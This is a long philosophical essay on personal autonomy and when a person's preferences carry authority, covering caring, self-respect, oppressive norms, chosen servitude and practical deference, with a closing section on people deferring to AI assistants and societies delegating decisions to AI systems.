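Someone who relies on caring alone must conclude that endorsement has no authority of its own. Endorsement is good evidence of what a person cares about, and it often expresses a care, but being reflective does not give it priority in a conflict. If the woman begs for the number at midnight, her sister should refuse because the earlier request came from cares that are deeper and less divided. When Friedman's housewife condemns her own ambition, that ambition may be more truly hers than the principles she judges it by.

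This conclusion is harder to accept when a person has made a decision but what she cares about has not yet changed to match. *Frankfurt on Caring and Wholeheartedness* describes Martin, who has tried to spend more time with his family but failed because he finds it such a chore. He resolves to come to care about his family's interests. If he asks a secretary to keep his evenings free, she surely has a reason to do it, even though he still finds evenings at home a chore. A defender of the caring theory could trace his request to something else he cares about, such as being a decent father. But the secretary doesn't need to know whether he has such a care, because his decision seems to be enough to give her a reason.

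The caring theorist can allow this by separating how far a preference is a person's own from what others may do about it. Suppose Nadia cares about farming but judges that she ought to stay in medicine, and decides to renew her hospital contract. Her wish to farm may be more her own than her judgement, but a colleague who noticed this would still not be entitled to withhold the contract or resign on her behalf.

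## Self-respect and other substantive requirements

A person can care deeply about something and reflect on it well while still assuming that she matters less than other people. Philosophers who think this assumption weakens the authority of her preferences argue that no purely procedural criterion is enough to establish that a preference is a person's own.

Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well at college and has plenty of friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* suggests that she has absorbed the fashion industry's idea that her worth depends on her appearance. She may endorse her wish for another beauty treatment and be able to give reasons for it. Benson doubted that she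 would have resisted the idea even if she had watched it take hold, so she seems to pass Christman's 1991 test too. Her wish is an adaptive preference, one that a person has fitted to oppressive or limited circumstances, usually without noticing.

Some philosophers would also require the student to have a certain attitude to herself, some would require her to be able to see through false norms, and others would require her to have actual power over her own life. A weakly substantive account makes a value such as self-respect a condition for autonomy, but does not directly limit what people can autonomously want. A strongly substantive account does set such limits, for example by holding that nobody can autonomously prefer to be subservient.

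### The standing to answer for oneself

In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, a husband tricks his wife into believing that she is losing her mind. Procedural accounts can easily explain what is wrong here, because she would reject the belief if she learned how he had produced it.

Benson's 1994 essay *Free Agency and Self-Worth* therefore changes the story. The husband is now a sincere Victorian doctor, and his wife is passionate, imaginative and prone to public outbursts. He diagnoses hysteria, following the best medical science of his day. She trusts that science, concludes that her judgement is unsound and withdraws from other people. Nobody has lied to her, and she has reasoned sensibly from what she was told. Benson thinks she has still lost some of her freedom, because she no longer has a sense of being worthy to act. She does not see herself as competent to answer for her conduct when others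 hold her to standards she thinks they may fairly apply.

*Free Agency and Self-Esteem* (Allen 2008) defends the procedural approach. The doctor's wife would also reject her opinion of herself if she learned that the diagnosis was wrong. But false information doesn't always make a decision unfree, since someone who takes an umbrella because of a mistaken forecast has lost no freedom. Allen answers that the forecast only gives a person false information to deliberate with, whereas the diagnosis stops the wife from using her deliberative skills at all. It damages her "primary self-esteem", the ability to evaluate her own abilities, character and conduct.

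This explains the difference between the two cases without limiting what anyone can want. But it makes good deliberation depend on a healthy relation to oneself, which is much of what Benson asked for. Christman's 2009 version faces a similar choice about what counts as an adequate description of a trait's history. If the description includes the fact that the diagnosis was false, the wife would probably repudiate her self-distrust, but nobody alive at the time could have told her it was false.

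Other philosophers focus on self-trust. Trudy Govier observes that many victims of rape and incest blame themselves and come to doubt their judgement, and argues that people who don't trust their judgement cannot rely on their reflection. A procedural theorist can accept this, because self-trust is needed only to make the procedure of reflection work. Carolyn McLeod goes further and treats self-trust as a moral attitude, an optimism about one's competence and integrity that must also be justified. In one of McLeod's cases, Anna grieves after a miscarriage at six weeks. When the people around her imply that there is little to grieve over, she begins to doubt that she can make sense of her feelings.

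Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, thinks self-respect explains all these cases. Self-respecting people see their plans as mattering as much as anyone else's, value their own capacity to reason, and care about living by values they think worth having. On this view, a choice is less autonomous the more a failure of self-respect motivates it. The first two parts of self-respect fit the doctor's wife well. The third seems too demanding, because Wilson takes it to imply that people lack autonomy in everyday choices if they never consider who they want to be. That would count against both brothers who joined the family firm without thinking about it, even the one whose commitment passes Christman's test.

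### Recognising false norms

Natalie Stoljar thinks a sense of one's own worth is not enough for autonomy. She relies on what she calls the feminist intuition, that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. Her main evidence is Kristin Luker's 1975 study of women who could have used contraception but didn't, became pregnant and had abortions.

As Wilson describes the study, some of the women deferred to other people who said contraception was wrong. Others did not think themselves capable of deciding about sex or contraception, and so never really decided. Benson can say that both groups lacked autonomy. But a third group accepted, on reflection, that good women do not have sex before marriage and so do not prepare for it. These women thought that they had the standing to decide and that they had decided well, so on Benson's account their choice was autonomous.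 Stoljar denies this, because they acted on a false and oppressive norm that they had internalised. She concludes that autonomy requires the competence to criticise a course of action by the standards that really apply to it.

However, a woman in the last group may have had other reasons. If her neighbours would shame her for keeping contraceptives in the house, she does benefit from avoiding them, even if the norm behind the shaming is false. To know whether the norm had impaired her judgement, we would have to know whether she could see anything wrong with it.

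Wilson also asks why false and oppressive norms should be treated differently from other norms. All socialisation narrows the alternatives people consider. Many brides never think of wearing anything but white, and this hardly shows that their choice of dress is not their own. Wilson's explanation is that oppressive norms do particular damage by teaching people that their worth depends on things it does not. This is plausible, but it gives different results from Stoljar's view. A devout woman might believe that nobody, man or woman, should have sex before marriage, and think no less of herself for having done so. If the norm is false and oppressive, Stoljar's intuition counts against her choice being her own, but a requirement of self-respect does not.

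Marilyn Friedman has the opposing intuition that many women in traditional and subordinate roles live by values worth caring about, without being slavish. Benson now largely agrees with her. In *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), edited by Veltman and Piper, he argues that Stoljar leaves too little room for women who have strong reasons to accept a traditional norm. He adds that women who once accepted such norms are often the ones who later criticise them from within, and that a theory should be able to count their criticism as autonomous.

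In the same chapter, Benson argues that autonomy depends on holding oneself answerable to others for what one does. He adds four conditions to rule out baseless confidence. A person must form her view of her own standing rationally, on her evidence. She must be able to get relevant information available in her society, so people whose information comes from state propaganda may not qualify. Her attitudes must not come from mind control that bypasses her reason. And the standards by which she answers for her conduct must be ones others could in principle share. None of this requires her to recognise that a particular norm is false.

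### Power over one's own life

Marina Oshana holds that someone is autonomous only if her situation gives her actual power and authority over matters that are important to the direction of her life. Oshana describes a woman living under the Taliban who is not allowed to support herself, or to travel without permission and a male relative, and who has no legal custody of her children and no say in their schooling. Any show of independence brings swift punishment. The woman may endorse all of this, but Oshana still denies that she is autonomous, because her way of life continues only as long as other people allow it.

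Oshana thinks that being free from interference today is not enough for autonomy if others could interfere whenever they liked. Stoljar (2017), in *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism*, illustrates this with young African-American men who live under arbitrary stop-and-search policies. Even on days when the police leave them alone, they could still be stopped.

Oshana's requirement puts no limit on what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a newly released prisoner who would prefer to go back to prison. He is autonomous despite that preference, as long as he is competent and free, and would stop being autonomous only if he went back.

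Under this requirement, Oshana holds that Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer and Nobel laureate who campaigned for women's rights, lacks autonomy because the Iranian state took away many of her political rights and her livelihood as a judge and attorney. Benson objects in Veltman and Piper's collection that this makes autonomy seem much rarer than it is, and that there are other ways to explain what is wrong with the domination of women.

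Oshana is talking about global autonomy, a person's whole condition, so she need not deny that Ebadi's campaign was her own. But for the same reason, her account is little help in judging the authority of particular preferences. If a woman whose husband controls the money asks a friend to help her open a bank account, her lack of power gives the friend an additional reason to help and does not weaken her request. Social position matters more as a reason to doubt what people say, since someone who faces punishment for complaining may say she is content when she is not.

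### Outcomes, reasons and competence

Defenders of procedural criteria often say their accounts are neutral about content. Freyenhagen, in *Autonomy's Substance*, argues that this could mean several things, because an account may restrict the outcomes a person can autonomously choose, restrict her reasons for choosing them, or require only that she have a certain competence.

| What the account restricts | Example | What it might imply for Nadia |
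|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Mill's view that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery | She could not autonomously sign a contract binding her to one farm for life |
| Reasons | A Kantian view that suicide can be autonomous, but not if the reason is to minimise pain | She could leave medicine for love of the land, but not because she thinks women make poor doctors |
| Competence only | Benson's view that a person must see herself as fit to answer for her conduct | She could leave for any reason, if she thinks the decision is hers to make and defend |

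An account is directly substantive if it places restrictions on outcomes or reasons, and indirectly substantive if it places them only on competence. Oshana's requirement doesn't fit in the table because it restricts people's circumstances. Stoljar's view could belong in either of the last two rows. Suppose a woman can see that a norm about how wives should behave is false, but follows it at family dinners to keep the peace with her mother. On one version of the view, no preference influenced by an oppressive norm can be autonomous, so hers is not. On the other, she only needs to be able to recognise the norm as false, which she can. The second version is more plausible because she knows what she is doing and why.

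Freyenhagen claims that no account can avoid norms altogether. Gerald Dworkin's procedural independence excludes manipulation, and calling an influence manipulative is already a criticism. Christman excludes manifest inconsistency, but consistency is one norm among others. A man who believes that he ought to look after his ailing mother and that he ought to join the resistance, although he can't do both, may be facing a real dilemma rather than reasoning badly.

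The claim is right about Dworkin and Christman but less clearly right about simpler accounts. Frankfurt's original hierarchy and Sripada's four marks of caring describe how a person's attitudes fit together, and a psychologist could apply them without making any value judgments. They become normative when someone adds that attitudes arranged in this way deserve respect, as anyone who proposes a criterion of authority must. Frankfurt's hierarchy alone also does not exclude manipulation, and the conditions that other philosophers add to exclude it depend on norms.

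A procedural theorist could reply that these norms concern good reasoning, not good living. Freyenhagen answers that reasonable people also disagree about what counts as evidence and about how to distinguish ethics from good reasoning.

Diana Meyers draws a more helpful distinction in Veltman and Piper's collection, between accounts that use values to tell people what to choose and accounts that use them only to describe how an autonomous person chooses. Her own list of skills depends on values such as self-esteem and resilience, but a person can use the skills to choose any sort of life. Even rational choice theory, which many regard as a model of neutrality, includes norms of consistency and knowledge of the relevant facts. So a procedural theorist can admit to relying on norms and still object to an account that rules out particular lives.

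Freyenhagen would judge an account by whether reasonable people could accept its norms after free and extended discussion, rather than by whether it is neutral. By this standard, even restrictions on which outcomes a person can autonomously choose may be acceptable. British rules cap the interest on some loans, and the German constitution voids agreements that restrict the right to form unions. Freyenhagen takes such laws to suggest that people cannot autonomously choose certain things.

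The inference is doubtful, because a state can refuse to enforce a ruinous loan without denying that the borrower wanted it. Freyenhagen admits that laws and court decisions often leave unclear whether they are based on autonomy or some other value. Public agreement also seems a better test of whether a law is legitimate than of whether a wish belongs to the person who has it. As Freyenhagen notes, there may once have been consensus on views about slavery and about women that now seem unreasonable.

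### Perfectionism

The most common objection to substantive accounts is that they are perfectionist. Perfectionism, in the sense that worries liberals, is the view that the state should promote a true ideal of the good life. If autonomy required living up to such an ideal, the state could interfere with people who rejected it and claim it was not overriding any autonomous choice. Christman makes this objection to Oshana, who he thinks has built an ideal of equality into autonomy.

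Stoljar replies that "perfectionism" can refer to three different claims: that some things are objectively good, that people ought to promote good lives, and that the state ought to favour whatever best promotes them. Oshana is committed to the first at most, and even that is uncertain, since she could be saying only that anyone who values autonomy must also value some degree of equality. Liberals who want the state to stay neutral can accept that some ideals are sound while denying that the state may promote them.

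Stoljar also denies that a perfectionist state must disrespect its citizens. People can lose a committee vote or a lawsuit without being disrespected, provided that others listened to their arguments and took them seriously. On this view, respect depends on how people are treated while a decision is being made, and does not require the decision to be neutral between their views.

Stoljar's first reply succeeds against the objection as Christman states it, but a theory can affect whose wishes count without involving the state. If Nadia's colleagues believed that wishes formed under a false norm had no authority, they could disregard hers even if no public policy required it. The comparison with a court also works less well for decisions about a person's own life. When Groll's patient Bob refuses the feeding tube, he is not presenting a case to his doctor. If she listened politely to his reasons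 and then operated, he could rightly complain that the decision was not hers to make.

Stoljar adds that Christman's account has moral commitments of its own, because he counts a severely limited education as a distorting factor. To give most women a real chance to question patriarchal ideas, a society would have to educate girls as well as boys, and not everyone agrees that it should. This is a good objection to calling his account morally neutral, though educating girls still leaves them free to decide how to live.

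### Disrespect and self-doubt

Another objection is that substantive accounts insult people who are already oppressed. Uma Narayan warns against seeing women in restrictive communities as dupes of patriarchy. She describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They know that these practices limit their education and movement and make them depend on men. They also value the modesty the practices signify and the standing they gain among other Muslim women. To say that their preference isn't their own seems to ignore the thought they have given it.

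The objection is strongest against accounts that judge a preference by its content. Andrea Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is willing to consider and respond to other people's criticisms, even if they don't convince her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous, but her judgment doesn't depend on what either woman believes. Her test is fairer to the Sufi Pirzadi women because it allows for differences among them.

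In Veltman and Piper's collection, Benson replies to Friedman's related worry that demanding accounts will deny people the special respect due to autonomous agents. Much like Knutzen, he argues that this respect usually depends on having the capacity for autonomy, not on using it every time. He also thinks a theory can be too generous in attributing autonomy. If we said the doctor's wife was simply choosing a quiet life, we would miss how her husband and his profession had injured her. Taking her seriously includes noticing that injury, but not making her decisions for her.

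Self-respect is also different from self-esteem. Many people who run their own lives have a low opinion of themselves, and a criterion that required confidence would disqualify them. Allen imagines Friedrich, who believes he is a hopeless misfit, unworthy of any company, and decides to become a hermit. Friedrich doesn't expect anyone to understand the decision, but he can still measure himself against his own ideals, and he resolved long ago to withdraw if society became intolerable. Allen thinks Friedrich chooses freely, although he lacks the confidence in his ability to explain himself that Benson requires.

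A defender of Benson could say that Friedrich doubts only whether others would understand him, not whether the decision is his to make. Similarly, a poet may think her poems are poor and still object if an editor rewrites them, because she doesn't doubt her standing to decide what goes into them. Requiring only this sense of standing would accommodate most people who doubt themselves. But it would also accommodate Benson's student, who may be quite sure that her appearance is her own business and be ready to defend her beauty treatments by the standards she accepts. A requirement strict enough to exclude her would also exclude many ordinary people.

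Wilson's account suggests a way to avoid this problem, because it depends on what motivates the particular choice. Suppose the adviser sincerely believed that Nadia was too fragile for hospital work, and told her so for a year. If she wants to farm because she now thinks her own hopes for a medical career don't matter, a failure of self-respect motivates her wish, and the wish has less claim to be her own. If the remarks hurt her but she would want to farm anyway, they don't count against the wish. Nadia may not be sure which is true. Her colleagues can tell her that they value her work and ask her to think again. But even in the first case they have little reason to overrule her, since she is still a competent adult and overruling her would treat her judgement as worthless when she has begun to do so herself.

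## Whether a person can autonomously choose servitude or total deference

A person may also put someone else's will before her own with no loss of confidence, because she thinks this is how she ought to live. The standard example is the Deferential Wife, whom the philosopher Thomas Hill described in his 1973 essay *Servility and Self-Respect*. She wears the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. When he can get a better job in another city, she moves willingly and treats her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. He doesn't defer to her about other things in return. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and she ranks the few she has below his. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

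Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, restates the original objection to the Deferential Wife. A servile person either doesn't know that she has equal basic rights as a human being or values those rights less than she should. On this view, deferring is not servile in itself. A woman who knows she has an equal say in where the couple live may still give way because the move matters more to her husband. The Deferential Wife gives way because she thinks she has less of a claim than he does.

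The wife's deference may be a serious moral mistake, but people can make moral mistakes autonomously. An egoist overrates his own standing, yet we still regard his greed as his own. Hill's criticism would need a further argument to show that the wife lacks autonomy, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a good one.

Procedural theorists mostly think a person can autonomously choose servitude or total deference. Gerald Dworkin thinks nothing in the idea of autonomy stops a person from defining himself as a slave and endorsing the attitudes that go with it. Christman allows that even a slavish desire can be autonomous. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, notes that Christman calls it "dangerous" to define autonomy so that a life of deference cannot qualify. Marilyn Friedman considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious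 beliefs about marriage. Friedman thinks abuse makes a person's choices a less reliable guide to what she cares about. But if the woman's faith matters most to her, she may knowingly rank her own future autonomy below it, and her choice passes the threshold for autonomy. Friedman still considers her less autonomous than someone who rejects such norms altogether.

Susan Babbitt takes the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she imagines giving the Deferential Wife full information, good reasoning skills and the ability to vividly picture the results of each choice. The Wife would still choose deference, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is. Babbitt concludes that such a self cannot be autonomous, and that the Wife would need something like a conversion before she could choose what is in her interest. Christman could accept this description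 and still conclude that the Wife is autonomous, because a preference she keeps after so much information and reflection seems to be deeply her own.

### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery should have no force. Other people normally leave an adult's voluntary choices alone because his choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least bearable, and because he is usually the best person to pursue his own good. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices. The reason for respecting his choices was to protect his liberty, so it cannot support a choice that ends it. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom doesn't require that he be "free not to be free".

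Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery depends on the sale being irrevocable, so it would not apply to a man who agreed every Monday to obey someone for a week. A man who sells himself and never changes his mind will go on obeying without a contract. The contract makes a difference only once he wants to leave, and enforcing it then means putting his earlier wish above his present one. Mill's argument is therefore a good reason not to enforce the contract, but it doesn't show that the wish to be a slave can't be a person's own.

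Critics have accused Mill of giving up utilitarianism here and treating autonomy as the greatest good. Fuchs (2001) defends Mill's consistency and finds at least three senses of autonomy in his work. Enoch complains instead that Mill was much less careful about polygamy, where he treated the women's consent as decisive. Enoch is unsure whether the state should intervene in such marriages, but thinks Mill overlooked how complicated the question was.

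Marina Oshana describes a man who freely and competently chose to become a slave and is content with his slavery. She thinks autonomy requires control over one's life, not just one's motives, so she can accept that he made the choice autonomously and still deny that he is autonomous now. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, quotes her general principle: "A person who abdicates his choices is not fully autonomous".

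Walsh tries to address this worry without restricting what people can choose. She would examine a choice at several points in time, asking whether the person was competent and able to engage with other perspectives when she first made it, and whether she still is. In one of Walsh's examples, a woman treasures her own arranged marriage but rejects one for her daughter. Her family's pressure made her choice less autonomous when she married, but she may autonomously choose the marriage today. Walsh says that deference can be autonomous if the right conditions hold at its beginning "and / or" as it continues. This leaves open the hardest case, in which someone chooses obedience thoughtfully at twenty but cannot imagine anything else at fifty. Mill's argument suggests giving more weight to her state at fifty, when she has to live with the arrangement.

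### Westlund's test of answerability

Walsh takes the idea of engaging with other perspectives from Andrea Westlund, whose test distinguished the two fundamentalist women in the previous section. Benson's *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (2011) broadly supports Westlund's approach. In the same symposium, Stoljar explains that the approach began as a criticism of Bratman, who thought a person's policies represent where she stands because they organise her life over time. Suppose someone adopts a strict exercise regime because she is depressed about her weight. The policy may organise years of her life, but a friend might still say that it reflects her depression rather than her own point of view. Westlund thinks the same is true of a wife with a settled policy of deferring to her husband, if her only basis for the policy is more deference.

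Westlund's test has roughly four parts:

1. Someone, real or imagined, raises a legitimate challenge to a commitment that guides what the person does. She does not have to justify herself to everyone on demand.
2. She takes the challenge as addressed to her and feels that she owes it a suitable response. The demand comes from within her as well as from the critic.
3. In responding, she takes up the critic's perspective as well as her own or her husband's.
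4. She is open to the possibility that she will be unable to defend the commitment. She doesn't have to win the argument or change her mind.

The ability to argue is not enough for autonomy. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, says that a deeply deferential woman may be capable of examining objections and constructing arguments, but she does not expect herself to do so. If her sister asks why she is giving up her job, she thinks the question is for her husband to answer.

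The test therefore excludes people whose deference goes this deep, people whose depression makes them impervious to criticism, and some people who are very sure of themselves. James Rocha discusses a comedy sketch character, a blind white supremacist who can still defend his views after learning that he is Black. Westlund thinks this man's values control him, because he cannot consider that they might be wrong. Severe self-doubt could disqualify a person too. But a woman who takes pride in serving her husband, and would discuss the arrangement seriously with a critic, is autonomous on this view even if she ranks her own interests second. Hill's description does not settle which kind of woman the Deferential Wife is.

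Stoljar objects that some people never face a challenge, so they may never use their disposition to answer one. Westlund accepts this but still sees an important difference between a person who would answer and one who would not. Most people have some values that nobody has ever questioned, and it would be odd to say that none of these were autonomous. Stoljar's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that people usually learn to answer for themselves through education and open debate, so a girl whose community denies her both may never develop the disposition. Under Westlund's test, she would then not be autonomous because of what other people did to her. Rocha, who thinks Westlund calls people autonomous too readily, suggests basing respect on the capability for autonomy rather than on autonomy itself, which would protect this girl better.

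Answerability seems relevant to what others should do. If the Deferential Wife is answerable, a friend who worries about the move can discuss it with her, and has good reason to accept her decision afterwards. If she isn't, talking to her is only an indirect way of arguing with her husband.

### Garnett on practical deference

In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett thinks that even an answerable Deferential Wife has lost some autonomy. To isolate this loss, Garnett stipulates that nobody threatens the wife and that she has good alternatives. Few real cases are like this. Many women defer because it is the best of their bad options, but then the problem lies in the options, as it does for a mugger's victim. Garnett is interested in the woman who would defer even with good options, because she regards deference as an ideal or a duty.

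It is difficult to explain how the deferential wife loses autonomy without making mysterious claims about her real self. Many philosophers think autonomy is government by a person's real self, and they avoid such claims by identifying this self by how the person's attitudes fit together or how she acquired them. But human psychology is so plastic that attitudes with almost any content could fit together in the right way. The wife may identify wholeheartedly with her role, believe she has good reasons for it and have acquired her values as other people acquire theirs. Garnett calls this the problem of the plastic self.

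Other philosophers say that a woman who chooses servitude or total deference lacks autonomy because her values are false. They then have to explain why having bad values is a failure of self-government, since a country can govern itself badly and still govern itself. Sonya Charles tries to narrow the claim to false beliefs that lead to subordination and perpetuate oppression. Garnett replies that a woman who believes she should sell herself into servitude tomorrow may not govern herself for long, but this doesn't show that she fails to govern herself today.

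Garnett's solution is to understand self-rule as the absence of rule by others, an idea from Oshana. One person has a disposition of practical deference to another if she is disposed to treat the other's wanting something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason in itself to bring it about. The Deferential Wife buys a dress because her husband wants her to, and she would have had an equally strong reason to buy a different one if he had wanted that. A robber's victim hands over his money, but he would have had just as strong a reason to stand on one leg if the robber had demanded it. The wife stands in the same relation to her husband's will, although he does not threaten her.

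Deferring to someone's will differs from trusting their expertise. Garnett imagines a patient whose doctor strongly recommends medicine X. The patient then learns from an email on the doctor's screen that the doctor has a grudge and wants the patient to take X because it will do harm, but judges Y to be best. A patient who trusts the doctor's expertise will now take Y, while one who defers to the doctor's will takes X. The same test could help with Nadia. If she learned that her adviser wanted her to farm but thought she would do better in medicine, and this made her more inclined to stay in medicine, she has been relying on the adviser's judgement. If she took up farming anyway to please the adviser, she has been deferring.

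Love is different again because it aims at the other person's interests. Garnett describes a woman whose elderly father wants to move in with her, but his needs are so complex that he would be better off in a care home. If she knows this, love gives her a reason to refuse him, while obedience would give her a reason to agree. His wishes still count, since a refusal might hurt him badly, but she weighs them as part of what is good for him.

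A wife who devoted herself to her husband's interests might worry us almost as much as one who obeyed him. Garnett compares this Doting Wife with a couple who dote on each other and with the devoted parent of a baby. These cases seem untroubling, but if devotion itself destroyed autonomy, the couple and the parent would lack it too. Garnett concludes that the Doting Wife's problem is injustice, because both spouses look after the husband's interests and neither looks after hers. Love can also be mutual in a way that deference cannot, since two people who each wanted only what the other wanted would have nothing to want.

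Practical deference can be difficult to recognise. A deferential person may recite good independent reasons for what she does, sometimes supplied by the person she obeys, even though they don't motivate her. A person can also seem deferential when she is not. Garnett imagines a woman who always wanted a grand house, designer clothes and a traditional marriage, and chose a husband who would want these things for her. She seems to obey him, but if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband.

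On Garnett's account, the Deferential Wife loses first-order autonomy because her husband's will rules her particular choices. She keeps second-order autonomy as long as she freely chooses to let it rule them and could set his wishes aside and act on her other reasons (both terms are Clare Chambers's). Garnett compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of serving in the army and enlists in wartime. Both are "autonomously nonautonomous". The soldier can no longer leave her post, but she is living the life she chose.

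Garnett thinks a fully self-authored life needs both kinds of autonomy. In Garnett's example, a young man who longs to be an architect takes over the family farm because his father tells him to and he thinks sons should obey. He never decides this was a mistake, though he often imagines life as an architect. He has more control than if his father had forced him at gunpoint, but less than if he had chosen farming for his own reasons. Garnett compares him to a novelist who agrees to write up someone else's plot.

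### Whether the life chosen is less autonomous

Shakespeare took many of his plots from other writers, which hardly makes him less of an author. He used them because they suited him, not because their inventors wanted him to. Garnett's comparison works if the novelist would have accepted any plot the other person supplied. Like Shakespeare, a son who takes up farming at his father's suggestion, having seen what is good about it, has not made his father the author of his life.

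Garnett's definition of practical deference comes close to describing ordinary respect, but its wording allows a distinction between them. A moral concern that gives everyone's desires equal weight is not deference, because it makes nobody's desires especially weighty. The distinction matters because, if respect were deference, everyone would lose some autonomy by respecting the authority of other people's preferences. In Groll's example, Bob refuses a feeding tube, and his doctor complies whether or not she thinks any good will come of it. She would comply with any competent patient's refusal, and she gives no weight to Bob's views about where she should live. She can therefore treat his preference as having authority without becoming subject to him.

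It is less clear that the Deferential Wife's loss always consists in someone ruling her. Imagine a fan who arranges her life around a singer's offhand remarks in interviews. She meets the definition, but the singer has never heard of her, so it seems strange to say he rules her. Someone who made every decision by tossing a coin would seem to have lost something similar, although a coin has no will. *The Abnegated Self* describes people who seem to transfer their agency to another person, external pressures or even an idea. These cases don't refute Garnett, who claims only that practical deference is enough to diminish autonomy, not that it is the only way to lose it. But they suggest that part of what the wife has lost is her own weighing of reasons, whoever or whatever replaces it.

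The most important difficulty is total deference. The wife's second-order autonomy depends on her being the one who decides to go on deferring, but her husband probably has wishes about that too. If she goes on deferring because he wants her to, that decision is itself deferential by Garnett's definition, and none of her current decisions is independent of his will. She is then the person Westlund excludes, whose only basis for deference is more deference. She may have begun the marriage for reasons of her own, but those reasons are in the past unless she can still consider them. So Garnett's conclusion holds for someone who defers about nearly everything but still decides for herself whether to defer, and not for someone who defers about that as well.

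Garnett thinks a woman's choice of a deferential marriage may deserve the same respect as other autonomous choices. A removal firm can help her move house without asking whose idea it was, and refusing would only subject her to one more person's will. But choosing the marriage does not give all her later decisions the same authority. Garnett notes that valid consent depends only on first-order autonomy, since someone on hallucinogenic drugs cannot consent to anything even if she took them freely. If the wife asked a clinic for euthanasia mainly because her husband wanted it, the staff would have grave doubts about her consent. Garnett leaves such cases open. It seems reasonable to require her to have more reasons of her own as a decision becomes graver and harder to reverse. Mill's slave contract differs from a week's service in the same two ways.

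### Deferring to an AI system

These distinctions can help us assess deference to AI systems, although people usually defer to a system's verdicts rather than its wishes, and it is unclear whether it has any wishes. Suppose Nadia asks an AI assistant whether a farm would be profitable, and it predicts a loss because of the rainfall. She treats this as evidence, and would discount it if she found that a rival buyer had tampered with the system. Like the patient who trusts a doctor's judgement, she remains autonomous even if she cannot check every calculation.

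She then tells the assistant to negotiate a lease below a certain rent, on land with reliable water. The assistant makes dozens of choices she never sees, but they all serve something she wants, and she could call off the negotiation, so this resembles hiring an agent. The arrangement changes if she makes the task so broad that it includes choosing the aim, for instance by asking the assistant to find her a better life and arrange it.

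Finally, Nadia resolves to do whatever the assistant says about her future. This is not quite practical deference in Garnett's sense, because she defers to a judgement rather than a will, and Garnett offers no theory of when deference to a judgement undermines autonomy. But Nadia would obey whatever the verdict was, which is also what made the Deferential Wife's case troubling. It matters whether anything could make her stop. A person who always follows a reliable system about drug interactions may still refuse if it tells her to take fifty tablets, or if she learns that its record is worse than she thought. Drug interactions also don't depend on what she cares about, whereas the right choice between farming and medicine partly does.

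Nadia might keep second-order autonomy even here if she regularly considered whether to go on obeying, but she would lose it if she left that question to the assistant too. On Westlund's test, she should be able to respond when her brother asks why the assistant's verdict settles the matter. If she passes his question to the assistant and reads out the reply, she is not answering for herself, however good the reply is. An AI system might also help her become more answerable by questioning her, provided she did the answering. In the symposium on Westlund, Christman points out that a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions if the purpose of answering critics is to give our commitments a better basis.

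A whole society could also hand decisions to AI systems. It would then matter whether a system was completing a task for people or governing them, which is close to the difference between Nadia's second and third uses of her assistant. A driverless car constantly makes life-critical decisions, but it is completing a task because the passenger chooses where to go. Other systems are harder to classify. One that allocates hospital beds is completing a task, but it also decides whose needs matter most unless people have told it whom to put first.

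The Deferential Wife gives up control of her own life, whereas a society that handed its decisions to an AI system would include people who had never agreed to it. Even if everyone alive did agree, Mill's objection would still apply to an arrangement they could not reverse, and their children would not have chosen it.

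## Authenticity and autonomy as separate sources of authority

The Deferential Wife's devotion may express her character better than anything else about her, even though her husband's wishes determine what she does. A person's preference can therefore be authentic, or really her own, without her being in control of what she does. It also seems possible for a person to be in control while acting on a preference that isn't authentic.

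Ruth has played the violin since she was six, and music has shaped where she lives, whom she married and how she spends her evenings. She has injured a tendon, and her surgeon has told her to rest her hand for three months or risk losing the use of it. Ruth agrees with him. She resolves every morning not to play, but plays every evening. She cares deeply about playing and isn't alienated from the wish to do it, but she can't stop herself from acting on it.

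Omar has avoided arguments all his life. At fifty, after months of thought, he decides to become someone who speaks his mind. When a colleague interrupts him in a meeting, he asks her to let him finish. He feels like an impostor and would find it much easier to keep quiet. Nothing in his settled character supports the request, but he made it deliberately and could have held back.

The colleague would wrong Omar if she kept interrupting him on the grounds that the real Omar doesn't mind. Ruth's case is less simple. Like the smoker with her cigarettes, she might give her violin to a friend to lock away and then ask for it back at night. The friend has good reason to refuse, but he needn't treat her love of music as foreign to her, like the unwilling addict's craving, and he could offer to take her to a concert instead.

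Here, "authentic" means fitting the character a person already has. If every competent decision counted as authentic, authenticity and autonomy could hardly conflict in a case like Omar's. Someone might still call his request authentic because it expresses his decision to change. *Becoming authentic* (Mortimer, 2025) separates authentic agency, which concerns how people act, from the authentic self, which concerns who they are, and argues that there is a dependency between them. Omar may already have authentic agency, but his new frankness is not yet part of who he is.

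### Autonomy without authenticity

Most of the philosophers discussed so far treat authenticity as part of autonomy, but Marina Oshana does not. Oshana (2006) requires autonomous people to have power over their lives, which shows at most that authenticity is not sufficient for autonomy. To show that it isn't necessary either, she uses the example of people who can neither get rid of nor embrace a part of themselves, such as a racial identity in a racist society. Suppose a Black lawyer finds that other people's ideas about race have shaped how she sees herself. She feels estranged from this part of her identity but can't shed it. She still chooses her work, her friends and her home, and has the power to carry out her choices, so it would be odd to say that she doesn't govern her life.

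Christman could reply that his test applies to particular traits, and that the lawyer may fail it for this trait alone. This seems right. Even if she governs her life as a whole, her wish to speak less in court might have less authority than her other wishes if it came from the estranged part of her identity.

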